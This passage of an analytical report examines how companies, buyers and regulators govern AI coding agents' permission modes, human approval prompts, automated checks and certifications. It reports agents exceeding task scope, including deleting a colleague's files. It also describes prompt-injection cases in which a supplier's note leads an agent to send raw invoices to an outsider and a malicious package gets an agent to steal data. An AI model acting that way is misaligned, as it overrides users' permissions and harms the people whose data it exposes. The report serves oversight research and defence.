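The comparison weakens the case that manual approval is much safer in practice, but it can't show how much harm either mode prevents.

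### When a person is worth asking

The case for human approval is strongest for a small number of risky actions. Even at the 13.6% catch rate, a 50-cent prompt before an action with a one-in-100 chance of a $20,000 loss avoids about $27 of expected loss. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends only logging low-risk steps and checking them afterwards, but generally requiring a preview or explicit approval for money transfers, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders.

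Asking less often may also improve reviewers' answers. If an agent asks only about risky actions, a larger share of its prompts will deserve a refusal, and reviewers have done better in tests where that share was higher. But asking less often won't be enough on its own, because even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of harmful actions. Li and colleagues found that warnings work best when they interrupt people and make the danger easy to verify.

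People are also more likely to stop a harmful action if they can recognize its consequences. In Yan's simulated day, where prompts described each action in plain language, 79% of participants who had to review every action refused to let the agent post publicly that the user was traveling. Only 12% refused an unrequested but mostly harmless call to the airport.

Approving an agent's plan is useful for settling what the agent should do, but a company would still need some check on the riskiest individual steps. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of single actions, which might be a reason to ask for approval at the plan stage. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person approving a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later command. For example, a plan to "remove the old test data" may be sensible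 even if the agent later names the wrong database. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewing agents' plans, adds that approval alone doesn't show how carefully anyone read the plan, and that developers sometimes assume the agent followed it so that they can review less code.

#### Mistakes the agent and the check share

A person may know something that neither the agent nor the automated check does. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checks in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a set of experiments but did not say to delete only the user's own. The agent also tried to delete a colleague's files, and the check approved the deletion.

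Across the benchmark, the three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the task permitted. In 132 of 143 such actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Giving Codex's check a more capable model didn't make up for the missing rules. The check then approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77.

The user who made the request could have stopped the deletion if the prompt had shown whose files they were. Anthropic's testers didn't know their projects that well, so their six catches out of 116 probably understate what an employee could add. The user could also have caught the mistakes in Anthropic's earlier test, where auto mode usually recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, because asking the user is the most direct way to find out.

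Even so, a company may do better to write down the missing rule once. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests, the checks approved only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. None of the agents attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs. These results are close to a best case. The benchmark was deliberately vague at first, and the researchers took the added rules from its answer key, whereas a real company's rules would have gaps.

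Neither people nor automated checks can recognize some harmful commands by reading them. Simon Willison, a programmer who accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, gives the example of a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch "model files" with a tool that actually steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and a person asked to approve the command would see the same ordinary-looking text. One remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and examine what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a database command, allowed by auto mode, that did what the user requested but also deleted three tables. A short report of the command's effects gave enough evidence to block it.

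#### Accountability

Companies may also want a named person to answer for important decisions, and some laws require human oversight. A record of who approved an action is useful after an accident, and the prospect of blame may make people more careful. But this only works if approvers have the time and information to refuse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users now bear almost all the burden of oversight but lack the tools to carry it out. Their review of earlier research also suggests that long use of automation erodes the skills a reviewer needs. They recommend that employers rotate reviewers and train them to recognize fatigue.

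A company that relies on human approval for accountability could test it as Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally showing staff a dangerous command that won't run. The company would learn how often its own staff catch such commands in their own work, which would make its approval records more useful to an auditor or insurer.

Human review can also let through actions that a model correctly flagged. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the agent's actions first and flagged doubtful ones for the participant to decide. It flagged all seven actions that went beyond the task, and participants then approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the task required. A company has to decide which error is worse for each kind of action. For irreversible actions, it may prefer a deny rule to an approval prompt.

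### Judging a whole sequence of actions

Some harm comes from steps that are each acceptable on their own. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and later emails someone outside the company. Either action may be routine, but together they may leak confidential data. A rule that forbids all outside email would stop useful work, and a person who sees only the email may have no reason to refuse it.

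Three researchers affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that works in this area, propose rules that take account of everything the agent has done so far. For each proposed action, the system estimates the probability of a violation based on which agent is acting, its previous steps and the state of the organization. It prompts a person only when a rule requires it, and attaches the relevant history. Their paper does not test the idea.

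Hossain and colleagues tested a system of this kind. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so an ordinary approval prompt looks fine. The researchers' monitor records where each file's contents came from and compares the proposed action with the user's restriction.

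They first used this information to improve the prompt. Eighty volunteers, divided among four designs, each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. Those who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the malicious requests, compared with 32.5% for those who also saw the user's restriction and a full log, and 24.2% for those who saw a statement of what the steps added up to. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, so most of the improvement came from having the information at all. The median decision took 33 seconds with the statement and 16 with the ordinary prompt. At $60 an hour, 33 seconds of reading costs 55 cents, which a company could justify for an occasional external transfer but not for every command.

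Letting the monitor block actions by itself worked better. In 120 malicious runs with one small language model, the agent carried out an unsafe action 52 times without the monitor and six times with it. With a second model, the number fell from 58 to seven. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks with the monitor on. The monitor detected 86% of the violations that depended on a combination of steps, but only 20% without its memory of earlier steps.

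The scenarios were scripted and used small models, and the monitor had a complete record of the agent's actions. When the researchers removed part of that record and had the monitor block anything it couldn't assess, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 77%. Companies whose staff use several vendors' agents, or sign in with personal accounts, would often have only a partial record too.

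## What administrators choose and what they cannot reach

Anthropic's Enterprise customers had about seven weeks to decide whether Claude Code should start in auto mode before Anthropic made that the default for them too. Some had already chosen it, but those that had not chosen a setting got the new default. An organization's current settings may therefore reflect the vendor's decision more than its own.

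### Changes to the enterprise default

When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and Team plans in August 2026, the mode stayed opt-in for Enterprise plans and for companies that reach Claude through its API or a cloud provider. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change, and that it planned to extend the default to these customers within about a month. The Claude Code release notes (Anthropic, 2026) date the extension to September 25 for cloud providers and September 28 for all remaining plans.

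That change covered only Claude Code. When Anthropic extended the default to most of its other apps in October, it again left out Enterprise plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before including their plans, but gave no date.

On September 29, Anthropic made auto mode the default for certain unattended scripted runs of Claude Code, including those through cloud providers. According to Anthropic, these runs start in Manual mode again from version 2.1.302, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the company running the jobs has arranged for something to approve it. Jobs for which an administrator had never set a mode would have gone from refusals to automated checks and back within about two months.

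Administrators also have to keep up with smaller changes. Claude Code's release notes have seven dated entries for the 12 days up to November 10. One change removed permission prompts for actions that a mod takes itself, even if the user's own ask rules require a prompt, though deny rules and the organization's policy still apply. Another added the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to prompts for shell commands, except where an ask rule or a hook forced the prompt. This affects companies that start their staff in Manual mode but leave auto mode available.

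Sometimes an administrator can only postpone a vendor's change. Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience* explains how the company is merging its chat app with Cowork. The merged app was due to turn on for Team plans on December 1, 2026, unless an account owner chose to keep it off. On February 1, 2027, Anthropic plans to retire the separate apps and move everyone who still uses them to the merged one.

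The merged app moves a chat into a Cowork session in Anthropic's cloud when a task needs one, without asking the user to switch. This happens even if the organization's owner has turned the Cowork setting off, so staff could still be using Cowork through chat. Claude Code's managed settings don't apply to those cloud sessions. The owner can still restrict which websites the agent's code may contact, and can block connectors or require approval for them.

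### Companies that adopted automated checks

Garner Health, Gusto and Nuro moved toward auto mode before it became the Enterprise default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how they use it. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they are better evidence of why some companies want automated checks than of how many do.

Garner Health gave Claude Code to its whole staff in February, including non-engineers, and connected it to systems such as Salesforce and Snowflake. Its platform team spent time compiling lists of approved commands, but Claude Code still rejected combinations of them. Making auto mode the default removed much of that work. The company also standardized how its engineers use agents and collects records of what the agents do. Evan Magnussen, who manages the platform team, said that letting everyone build their own workflows without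 those records "would be very dangerous".

Gusto makes software for small businesses, and according to Anthropic, fatigue with prompts was pushing Gusto's engineers toward bypass mode. Gusto found that auto mode had blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. In bypass mode, most of those actions would have gone ahead, although some were probably harmless.

At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineer Kai Zhou built his own system before auto mode was available. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode. Nuro's engineers also forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents.

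Whether these companies imposed more caution depends on what their staff would have done otherwise. Staff who used to approve every command by hand now see fewer prompts, while those who would have used bypass mode now have a check on most risky actions. Gusto's choice fits the claim that institutions offset users' preferences, because it gave engineers who were moving away from checks altogether a reason to accept one. Garner Health's choice is harder to classify because Vorwerck doesn't report how many Garner employees had been using bypass mode.

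### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon is the best-known company reported to have tightened approvals after an accident, though it denies part of the reporting. In March 2026, its retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which blocked checkout for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cited internal documents obtained by CNBC in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. Fortune (2026) reported that Treadwell's plans included having more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) described the rule as applying to changes by junior developers.

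Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false". It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had drawn bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code caused none of them.

However, NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule covered all changes to those systems, not just those made with AI. It would still apply to code that an agent wrote.

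The reset is evidence that a large employer will accept slower work after expensive failures, at least for a while and on its most important systems. But unlike an approval prompt, the added review applies to proposed code changes before they go live, and an agent with access to a live system can do damage without proposing one. Tech Brew cites a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 by "deleting and then recreating" part of a cloud environment. Amazon blamed that outage on people. Whoever was at fault, a second review of proposed code might not have prevented it.

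Extra reviews also take up more of reviewers' time as agents produce more code. Tech Brew notes that companies can now generate far more software than they can easily review. If a team's output rises by 25% and each change needs two reviews instead of one, reviewers have two and a half times as much to do. They may then read less carefully, which would undo some of the benefit of the extra reviews.

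### Output as a motive

Employers want to avoid losses, but they also pay for agents to get more work done. Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who adopted auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, which are code changes submitted for others to review and merge).

This comparison may not show that auto mode caused the increase. Suppose a company's most enthusiastic developers produce ten pull requests a week and everyone else produces eight. If only the enthusiasts adopt auto mode, adopters will produce 25% more even if it has no effect. Developers may also adopt it when they have routine work that is easy to delegate, or when they start using a better model. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared the same people before and after, or adopters with everyone else.

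Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output, because an agent can split one change into several requests or produce changes that need a lot of repair. A company could get a better estimate by switching randomly chosen teams to auto mode a month before the rest, then comparing how much of each group's work was still in use some time later.

Some gain is plausible, though. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Zhou once left an agent running from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests in the morning. With manual approval, the agent would probably have stopped at the first approval prompt.

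Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer's agent takes 100 actions a day that would need approval in Manual mode, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $20,000 loss. If nothing stops them, the expected loss is $200 a day. At $60 an hour, the developer's eight-hour day costs $480, so 25% more output would be worth $120 a day to the employer if the extra work were as valuable as the rest. The table uses the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment and assumes that auto mode and bypass mode raise output equally.

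| Permission mode | Harmful actions caught | Expected loss per day | Extra output per day | Extra output minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 13.6% | $173 | $0 | −$173 |
| Bypass | 0% | $200 | $120 | −$80 |
| Auto | 89% | $22 | $120 | +$98 |

Between Manual mode and bypass mode, the company would do better with bypass, because the extra output is worth more than the $27 of losses that manual approval prevents. This holds for any output gain above about 6%. Auto mode lets the company have both the extra output and the lower losses, which may be why the companies in Anthropic's accounts describe it as both a safety measure and a productivity measure.

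The 25% also seems too high, unless interruptions cost more than the example assumed. A gain of $120 over 100 prompts comes to $1.20 per prompt, more than twice the 50 cents assumed earlier. If auto mode raised output by only 5%, the gain would be worth $24 a day and bypass mode would do slightly worse than Manual. Auto mode would still do best by a wide margin, because most of its advantage in this example comes from preventing losses.

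### Disagreements inside a company

No single person or department in a company weighs output against losses. Managers may see the number of pull requests every week, while the accident in the example happens to a given developer only about once every 100 working days. A manager whose team hasn't had an accident yet has little reason to slow the team down. Security and legal staff are more likely to hear about the accidents and get little credit for the extra output.

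Nuro had this disagreement before it adopted auto mode. Engineers hated watching for approval prompts, but Vorwerck reports that skipping permissions altogether was too dangerous for the company to approve on security and legal grounds. Auto mode was a compromise that neither side had started with, and it depended on someone building or selling an automated check. With only Manual and bypass modes, the company would have had to overrule one side.

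Amazon's leadership seems to have given conflicting signals. Roytburg reports that the company was pressing its engineers to use AI tools while Treadwell acknowledged that it had not fully established safeguards for those tools. An engineer could reasonably conclude that they had to use the tools but did not have to use them slowly.

Individual engineers sometimes add caution that their employer doesn't require. Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding, but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf. Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages because he doesn't like Claude to act for him when he communicates with others. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck.

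These three users are probably more careful than most, since their employers or Anthropic picked them to talk about safety. Even so, their choices suggest that caution can come from users as well as institutions. All three restored human approval for a few kinds of action that could embarrass them or do serious damage. At Garner Health, the teams working on core intellectual property had been the most skeptical of skipping permissions, and they adjusted the automated check to suit their own work. A single company-wide policy might have been too loose for those teams or too strict for everyone else.

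### What governance surveys measure

A few named companies aren't enough to show what organizations generally do, and the available survey figures measure something slightly different. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the consulting firm Deloitte that only one in five businesses reports having a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte and Trout both have some interest in showing that companies are unprepared. Deloitte sells advice on such matters, while Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and the report argues for building an insurance market for AI agents.

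If the figure is roughly right, most companies had not worked out who may deploy an agent, what it may do and who answers for it. They are therefore less likely to have carefully chosen permission settings for every agent their staff used. Some of the four in five may still have restricted agents, because a company can forbid them entirely, or lock them all to Manual mode, without having what its managers would call a mature model.

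Mature governance does not necessarily mean more prompts, as Garner Health shows. A survey about restrictions would need to cover whether staff can turn on bypass mode, whether anyone has tested this, and which actions still need a person's approval. Engineers might answer differently from executives, because engineers find out what the settings allow.

The one-in-five figure also counts companies, while the claim about institutions concerns agent use. Large companies employ more people and can more easily afford staff to manage their agents. If the well-governed fifth accounted for 60% of agent use, most use would be under mature governance. If that fifth consisted mainly of cautious companies that had barely started using agents, the share of use under mature governance could be far below 20%.

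Trout and colleagues also cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had "intentionally slowed implementation due to concerns over potential errors and malfunctions". This caution wouldn't show up in permission settings, because a company that delays a rollout has fewer agents that could go wrong. The survey suggests that many employers worry about losses. But leaders may prefer to attribute a delay to prudence when the real cause was cost or disorganization, and slowing a project doesn't control the agents already in use.

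### Use that the employer did not approve

If a company slows or restricts its official rollout of agents, some employees may use them without permission, through personal accounts or tools that the company's settings don't control. Employees who most dislike the official settings are presumably the most likely to do this, so a strict policy may miss the users it would have affected most.

This also makes unsanctioned use hard to measure. An administrator's records cover only the sessions the organization manages, so an executive who answers a survey from them could truthfully report that every known agent is under control. Asking employees directly would uncover more unsanctioned use, though some would hesitate to admit breaking a rule, especially if their employer ran the survey.

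A restriction can still be worthwhile if some people evade it. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 developers use bypass mode, and the company forbids it. Twenty switch to auto mode, and the other ten keep using bypass mode on personal accounts. Based on the table, the 20 who comply reduce the company's expected losses by $3,560 a day. The ten who move may become more dangerous, because the company's deny rules no longer apply to their agents and nobody keeps a record of what those agents do. But to cancel the benefit, each of the ten would have to add $356 a day to the $200 of expected loss they were already causing.

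The result depends on how many people comply. If the company had also forbidden auto mode, more of the 30 might have moved to personal accounts, and those who stayed would have gained only the small protection that manual approval gives. If 20 left and ten returned to Manual mode, the company would save only $272 a day, and an extra $14 of expected daily loss from each person who left would cancel that saving. A company worried about unsanctioned use therefore has reason to offer an automated check that people will accept, as Gusto did.

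Administrators can also make evasion harder. In September 2026, Anthropic added a managed setting that limits which providers a computer may use to reach Claude. That would stop an employee from using a private cloud account to run Claude Code on a company laptop.

### Users with no administrator

Individuals on Anthropic's Pro and Max plans have no organization controlling their settings, so Anthropic has the most direct influence over how often their agents ask for permission. When it changed the default mode in August, it probably gave some of them more protection and others less human oversight. According to Anthropic, users who had saved a different starting mode kept it, but Claude Code asks them once whether to switch to auto mode. A user who prefers bypass mode can decline and keep using it.

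Freelancers often work on their clients' systems. If an agent deletes a customer database, the client may lose far more than the freelancer, yet the freelancer chooses the agent's permission mode on their own computer. The client can protect itself, whatever agent the freelancer uses, by limiting what the freelancer's account can change.

In a very small firm, the administrator and the user may be the same person. The owner of a five-person company can buy a Team plan and forbid bypass mode, but an owner who is also the main developer can lift the ban at any time. Such owners bear most of the firm's losses, so they have a reason to be careful that an employee lacks. But they may have nobody whose job is to read release notes, so a change like the merged Cowork app is more likely to take effect without anyone considering it.

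These users matter to the third premise, that institutions impose caution over most agent use. A restriction adds caution only when the user would otherwise have chosen a looser setting. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin in bypass mode, so even a universal ban on that mode would change the starting mode of only those sessions. It would be more useful to know how many of them administrators could reach and would restrict.

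Institutions would prevent most bypass use only if the product of three shares exceeded one half: the share of bypass sessions in organizations with an administrator, the share of those sessions that the organization's settings apply to, and the share of those in which the administrator forbids bypass mode. If the three shares were equal, each would have to be about 80%. At 70% each, institutions would stop only about a third of bypass use. Anthropic's published figure doesn't separate personal accounts from company ones, but if hobbyists and freelancers account for many of the sessions, the first share alone could keep the product below one half.

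## What buyers and auditors require

A corporate buyer can influence an agent before anyone installs it. If a vendor changes its product to win a sale, the change may also reach other customers, including those with no administrator. But certificates and laws push vendors toward spending limits, stop buttons and logs more than toward approval prompts.

### One purchase

Suppose an online retailer wants an agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds. The retailer pays about 1,000 refunds a day, averaging $40 each. The vendor's standard product lets the agent refund any order without asking anyone.

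The retailer's security team first sends the vendor a questionnaire about which systems the agent can reach, how much it can refund, who can stop it and what it records. The vendor can answer some of these questions with a certificate or an auditor's report. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) claims that purchases slow down because companies struggle to prove that their agents are safe. Drata sells compliance software, so it profits from that worry, but a vendor whose sale is on hold still has a reason to get certified.

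The retailer could require its staff to approve every refund. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 approvals a day would take more than eight hours and cost the retailer about $500 at $60 an hour. It would also lose much of the benefit of having an agent. If 3% of refunds exceed $100, approving only those would take 15 minutes a day and cost $15.

The retailer therefore asks for four things in the contract: staff approval for refunds over $100, a $5,000 limit on total refunds in any hour, a way to stop refunds at once, and a log of every refund. The hourly limit matters because someone who learned to trick the agent could request hundreds of $99 refunds, which need no approval. If staff noticed and stopped the agent within two hours, it could have paid out at most $10,000.

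Other terms apply after the sale. The retailer may want notice before the vendor switches to a different model or raises the approval threshold, since either change could undo what the retailer agreed to. Audit rights would let the retailer, or an auditor it chooses, inspect the agent's settings, logs and test results.

If the vendor refuses, the retailer can buy elsewhere, but this threat only works if the sale is worth more to the vendor than the change would cost. A vendor that would have to spend $60,000 to build an approval feature might give up a customer who pays $20,000 a year, but not one who pays $500,000. Once the feature exists, the vendor can offer it to everyone at little extra cost, but it may leave the feature off by default because other buyers want fewer interruptions. The retailer's purchase would then let more administrators require approval without changing how most of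 the agents behave.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is a certification for agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, launched in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to an international financial body in July 2026, includes the requirements from that month's release of AIUC-1. These requirements distinguish between controls a vendor should have and controls it may have, and some of the requirements are entirely optional.

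| Subject | What the standard describes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A person confirms sensitive actions before the agent takes them | Supplemental |
| Escalation | The system flags high-risk outputs for human review | Optional |
| Intervention | Users can pause, stop or redirect the agent | Optional |
| Tool limits | The agent uses only approved tools, within rate limits and transaction caps | Core |
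| Logs | The vendor records inputs, processing steps, outputs and tool calls | Core |
| Tests of tool use | Outside experts check whether the agent takes unauthorized actions | Core, at least every three months |

A vendor can therefore get a certificate for an agent that never asks for approval. AIUC gives an example much like the retailer's, in which an agent might issue an unauthorized refund. The core controls are approved tools, transaction limits and records, while human approval is optional for the company. The retailer's hourly limit corresponds to a core control, but its $100 approval threshold doesn't.

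The standard is stricter about changes to the agent itself. A vendor has to name someone to approve changes such as choosing a new model or removing a guardrail. Vendors are also expected to tell users when an agent is carrying out tasks without human oversight, though not necessarily to prevent it from doing so.

Buyers could miss these distinctions if they read only a summary. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says the safety part of AIUC-1 includes human reviews of flagged outputs. *AIUC-1 Certification*, from the customer-service agent vendor Fin, lists "weak escalation controls" among the risks the standard covers. Both descriptions fit the full text, but a certified vendor may have skipped the parts on human review.

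The logging requirement also makes it optional for vendors to record who approved an action and to protect the logs against tampering. A buyer who wants proof of approval, such as the retailer, would need to put both in its contract. AIUC warns against treating a model's explanation of its reasoning as a reliable record, because the explanation may not match the steps the model took. It recommends recording the agent's tool calls, their results, and any approvals or overrides.

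#### Evidence and repeated tests

Outside auditors assess the vendor's controls, while AIUC tests the agent and then decides whether to issue the certificate. According to Sensiba, an audit firm that offers this service, the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. *D004 Third-party testing of tool calls*, myctrl.tools' copy of one requirement, lists what the report on tool-use tests has to cover: the risks tested, the methods and findings, and the deadlines for fixing any problems.

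A tester might pose as a customer and try 1,000 times to get the refund agent to grant a refund that the retailer's policy forbids. If the agent refused every time, the retailer could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 0.3%, provided the attempts resembled those of real fraudsters. With 50 fraudulent requests a day, a 0.3% failure rate would still mean about one wrongful refund a week, so the retailer would have good reason to keep its hourly limit even after a perfect test.

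None of the outside tests in AIUC-1 measures whether the people who approve actions would notice a bad one. A retailer that relies on its staff to check refunds over $100 would have to plant a few fraudulent requests to find out whether the staff catch them.

The agent may also change between tests. If the vendor updated the refund agent as often as Anthropic updates Claude Code, the latest quarterly result would usually be for an older version. AIUC recommends that financial firms reassess an agent after any material change, which it defines to include changes to the model, tools, permissions or approval thresholds. This would work for the retailer only if the contract required the vendor to report such changes.

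### How ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 differ

Many vendors already hold other certificates or reports, but these cover how vendors run their business more than what their agents do. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers an organization's system for managing AI, not an agent's behavior. An auditor checks, for example, whether the organization has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and reviewed its own performance. A vendor could meet the standard while letting its agent issue refunds without human approval, if it had assessed the risk and documented its decision.

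SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's controls, based on criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. Suppose the refund vendor lists supervisor approval of large refunds as a control. A Type 2 auditor could sample large refunds and check that each has a recorded approval. This would show whether the agent had skipped the step, but not whether supervisors read what they approved. Zeltser points out that SOC 2 does not cover the agent-specific risks that AIUC-1 targets, such as hidden instructions that misdirect an agent.

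AIUC-1 is the only one of the three that requires testers to try to make the agent misbehave, but it also includes a good deal of ordinary auditing. BSI, which also certifies organizations under ISO/IEC 42001, says its part of the AIUC-1 process is to assess governance, policies, processes and operational controls. These matter because an agent that passes a test may fail it three months later if nobody at the vendor is responsible for checking updates. Zeltser suggests that buyers ask whether a vendor with AIUC-1 also holds ISO/IEC 42001.

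A buyer who cares specifically about approval prompts can use a much simpler test. LatticeFlow, an AI evaluation company, has one for agents built on Anthropic's platform. It lists the agent's tools and checks whether each one needs human approval, except those that are disabled or expressly exempted. A company could repeat the test after every update. But an agent would pass even if the person answering its prompts approved them all without reading them.

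### Approval, intervention and records

If a contract requires only "human oversight", the vendor can choose whether to provide human approval, a kill switch or logging. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) lists these as separate mechanisms, and only human approval requires the agent to wait.

| Demand | What it means for the refund agent | Can an uninterrupted agent satisfy it? |
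|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Every refund waits for an employee | No |
| A person can intervene | An employee can stop the agent or reverse a refund | Yes, if someone notices in time |
| The company records actions | The log shows each refund and the reason for it | Yes |

Being able to intervene is more useful when actions are slow or reversible. An employee may be able to cancel a refund before the payment goes through, but can't take back an email containing another customer's address. Someone also has to be watching or receive an alert. Otherwise, the agent may finish hundreds of actions before anyone thinks to stop it. Records don't prevent harm by themselves, but they help the company find out what happened and which customers it affected.

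Some requirements sound more demanding than they are. HITRUST, which sets security requirements mainly for health care, requires that people be able to intervene in actions such as sending emails or modifying records "if deemed necessary". An agent could send emails without asking and still comply, as long as an employee could stop it.

Most buyers will want some mixture of the three. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility into those the agent takes alone, those it reports and those it needs approval for. The refund agent might pay $20 by itself, notify staff when it changes a delivery address and wait for approval to pay $300. AWS recommends an automated check before anything reaches a human reviewer, and a log of each decision with the reviewer's name and reasons. It also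 advises against approving all future operations of one type without limits, as many Claude Code users do with broad allow rules.

### What the law requires

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that handles refunds probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but its vendor would still have to make sure customers knew they were dealing with an AI.

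If the retailer also used an agent to decide which customers could buy on credit, Articles 14 and 26 would become relevant. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The amount of oversight should reflect the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and generally keep its logs for at least six months.

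These articles require intervention and records, but they don't generally require a person to approve each action. The Act does require approval for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Since lawmakers wrote an explicit rule for this case, it is hard to read one into the rest of Article 14. EU data-protection law separately restricts some fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, which could matter for the credit agent.

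The Act's duties for uses such as credit and hiring were originally due to begin in August 2026. According to the AI Governance Handbook, an online guide, an agreement of May 7, 2026 postponed them to December 2027. A three-year contract signed now would still be running then, so the retailer may want the vendor to promise the necessary controls in advance. Public bodies that deploy high-risk systems will generally also have to assess how those systems affect people's rights, and the assessment must cover how they will carry out human oversight.

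Companies could meet these duties with little more than a policy document and a stop button. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, suggests the more useful step of measuring how different review screens affect the time people take, how often they override the system and how well they decide in calibration cases. The Act doesn't specify such a test, but the results would be better evidence that oversight works than a list of trained staff.

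#### US federal purchasing

The US Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on using AI, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, covers the contract terms agencies need to meet those duties, and neither memorandum requires approval of every action.

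A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, added terms on the truthfulness and ideological neutrality of language models. A vendor could meet those terms with an agent that never pauses for approval. The federal government is a large enough customer to get vendors to change their products, but it has used some of that influence for purposes unrelated to approval.

#### Advice to financial firms

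Financial firms have more specific advice about when agents should ask. It comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators but can't bind firms itself. In June 2026, the FSB (2026) proposed 12 practices for using AI in all types of financial institution. A summary by the law firm Skadden, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), says the practices create no new international standards but will probably influence how regulators supervise firms.

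The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the oversight advice in the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) draft. According to AIUC, the draft also covered transaction controls, kill switches and boundaries for human approval. In October, the FSB said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

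This advice comes closer to requiring approval prompts than the general EU and US rules do. It also fits the evidence that people review a few risky actions better than a constant stream of routine ones. But if each firm decides which actions need approval, one bank's agent might have to ask before any payment over $1,000 and another's only above $1 million. Whether the advice adds much caution will depend on how closely national regulators examine those choices.

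### What a certificate can miss

A retailer may learn little about the agent it is buying from the vendor's certificate, even if the certificate is genuine. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 lets the vendor decide what counts as an agent and which one to certify. The vendor might certify a version that only answers questions, then sell the retailer one that can also issue refunds. Zeltser adds that documentation alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society. He advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the most recent quarterly results.

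AIUC itself says that a vendor's certificate doesn't show whether a customer has configured and controlled a particular agent properly. In the refund example, the vendor's hourly limit may work perfectly while the retailer has set it to $5 million.

#### Auditors and their incentives

Vendors choose their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. According to Zeltser, competition for repeat business and promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. AIUC has further conflicts of interest, because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

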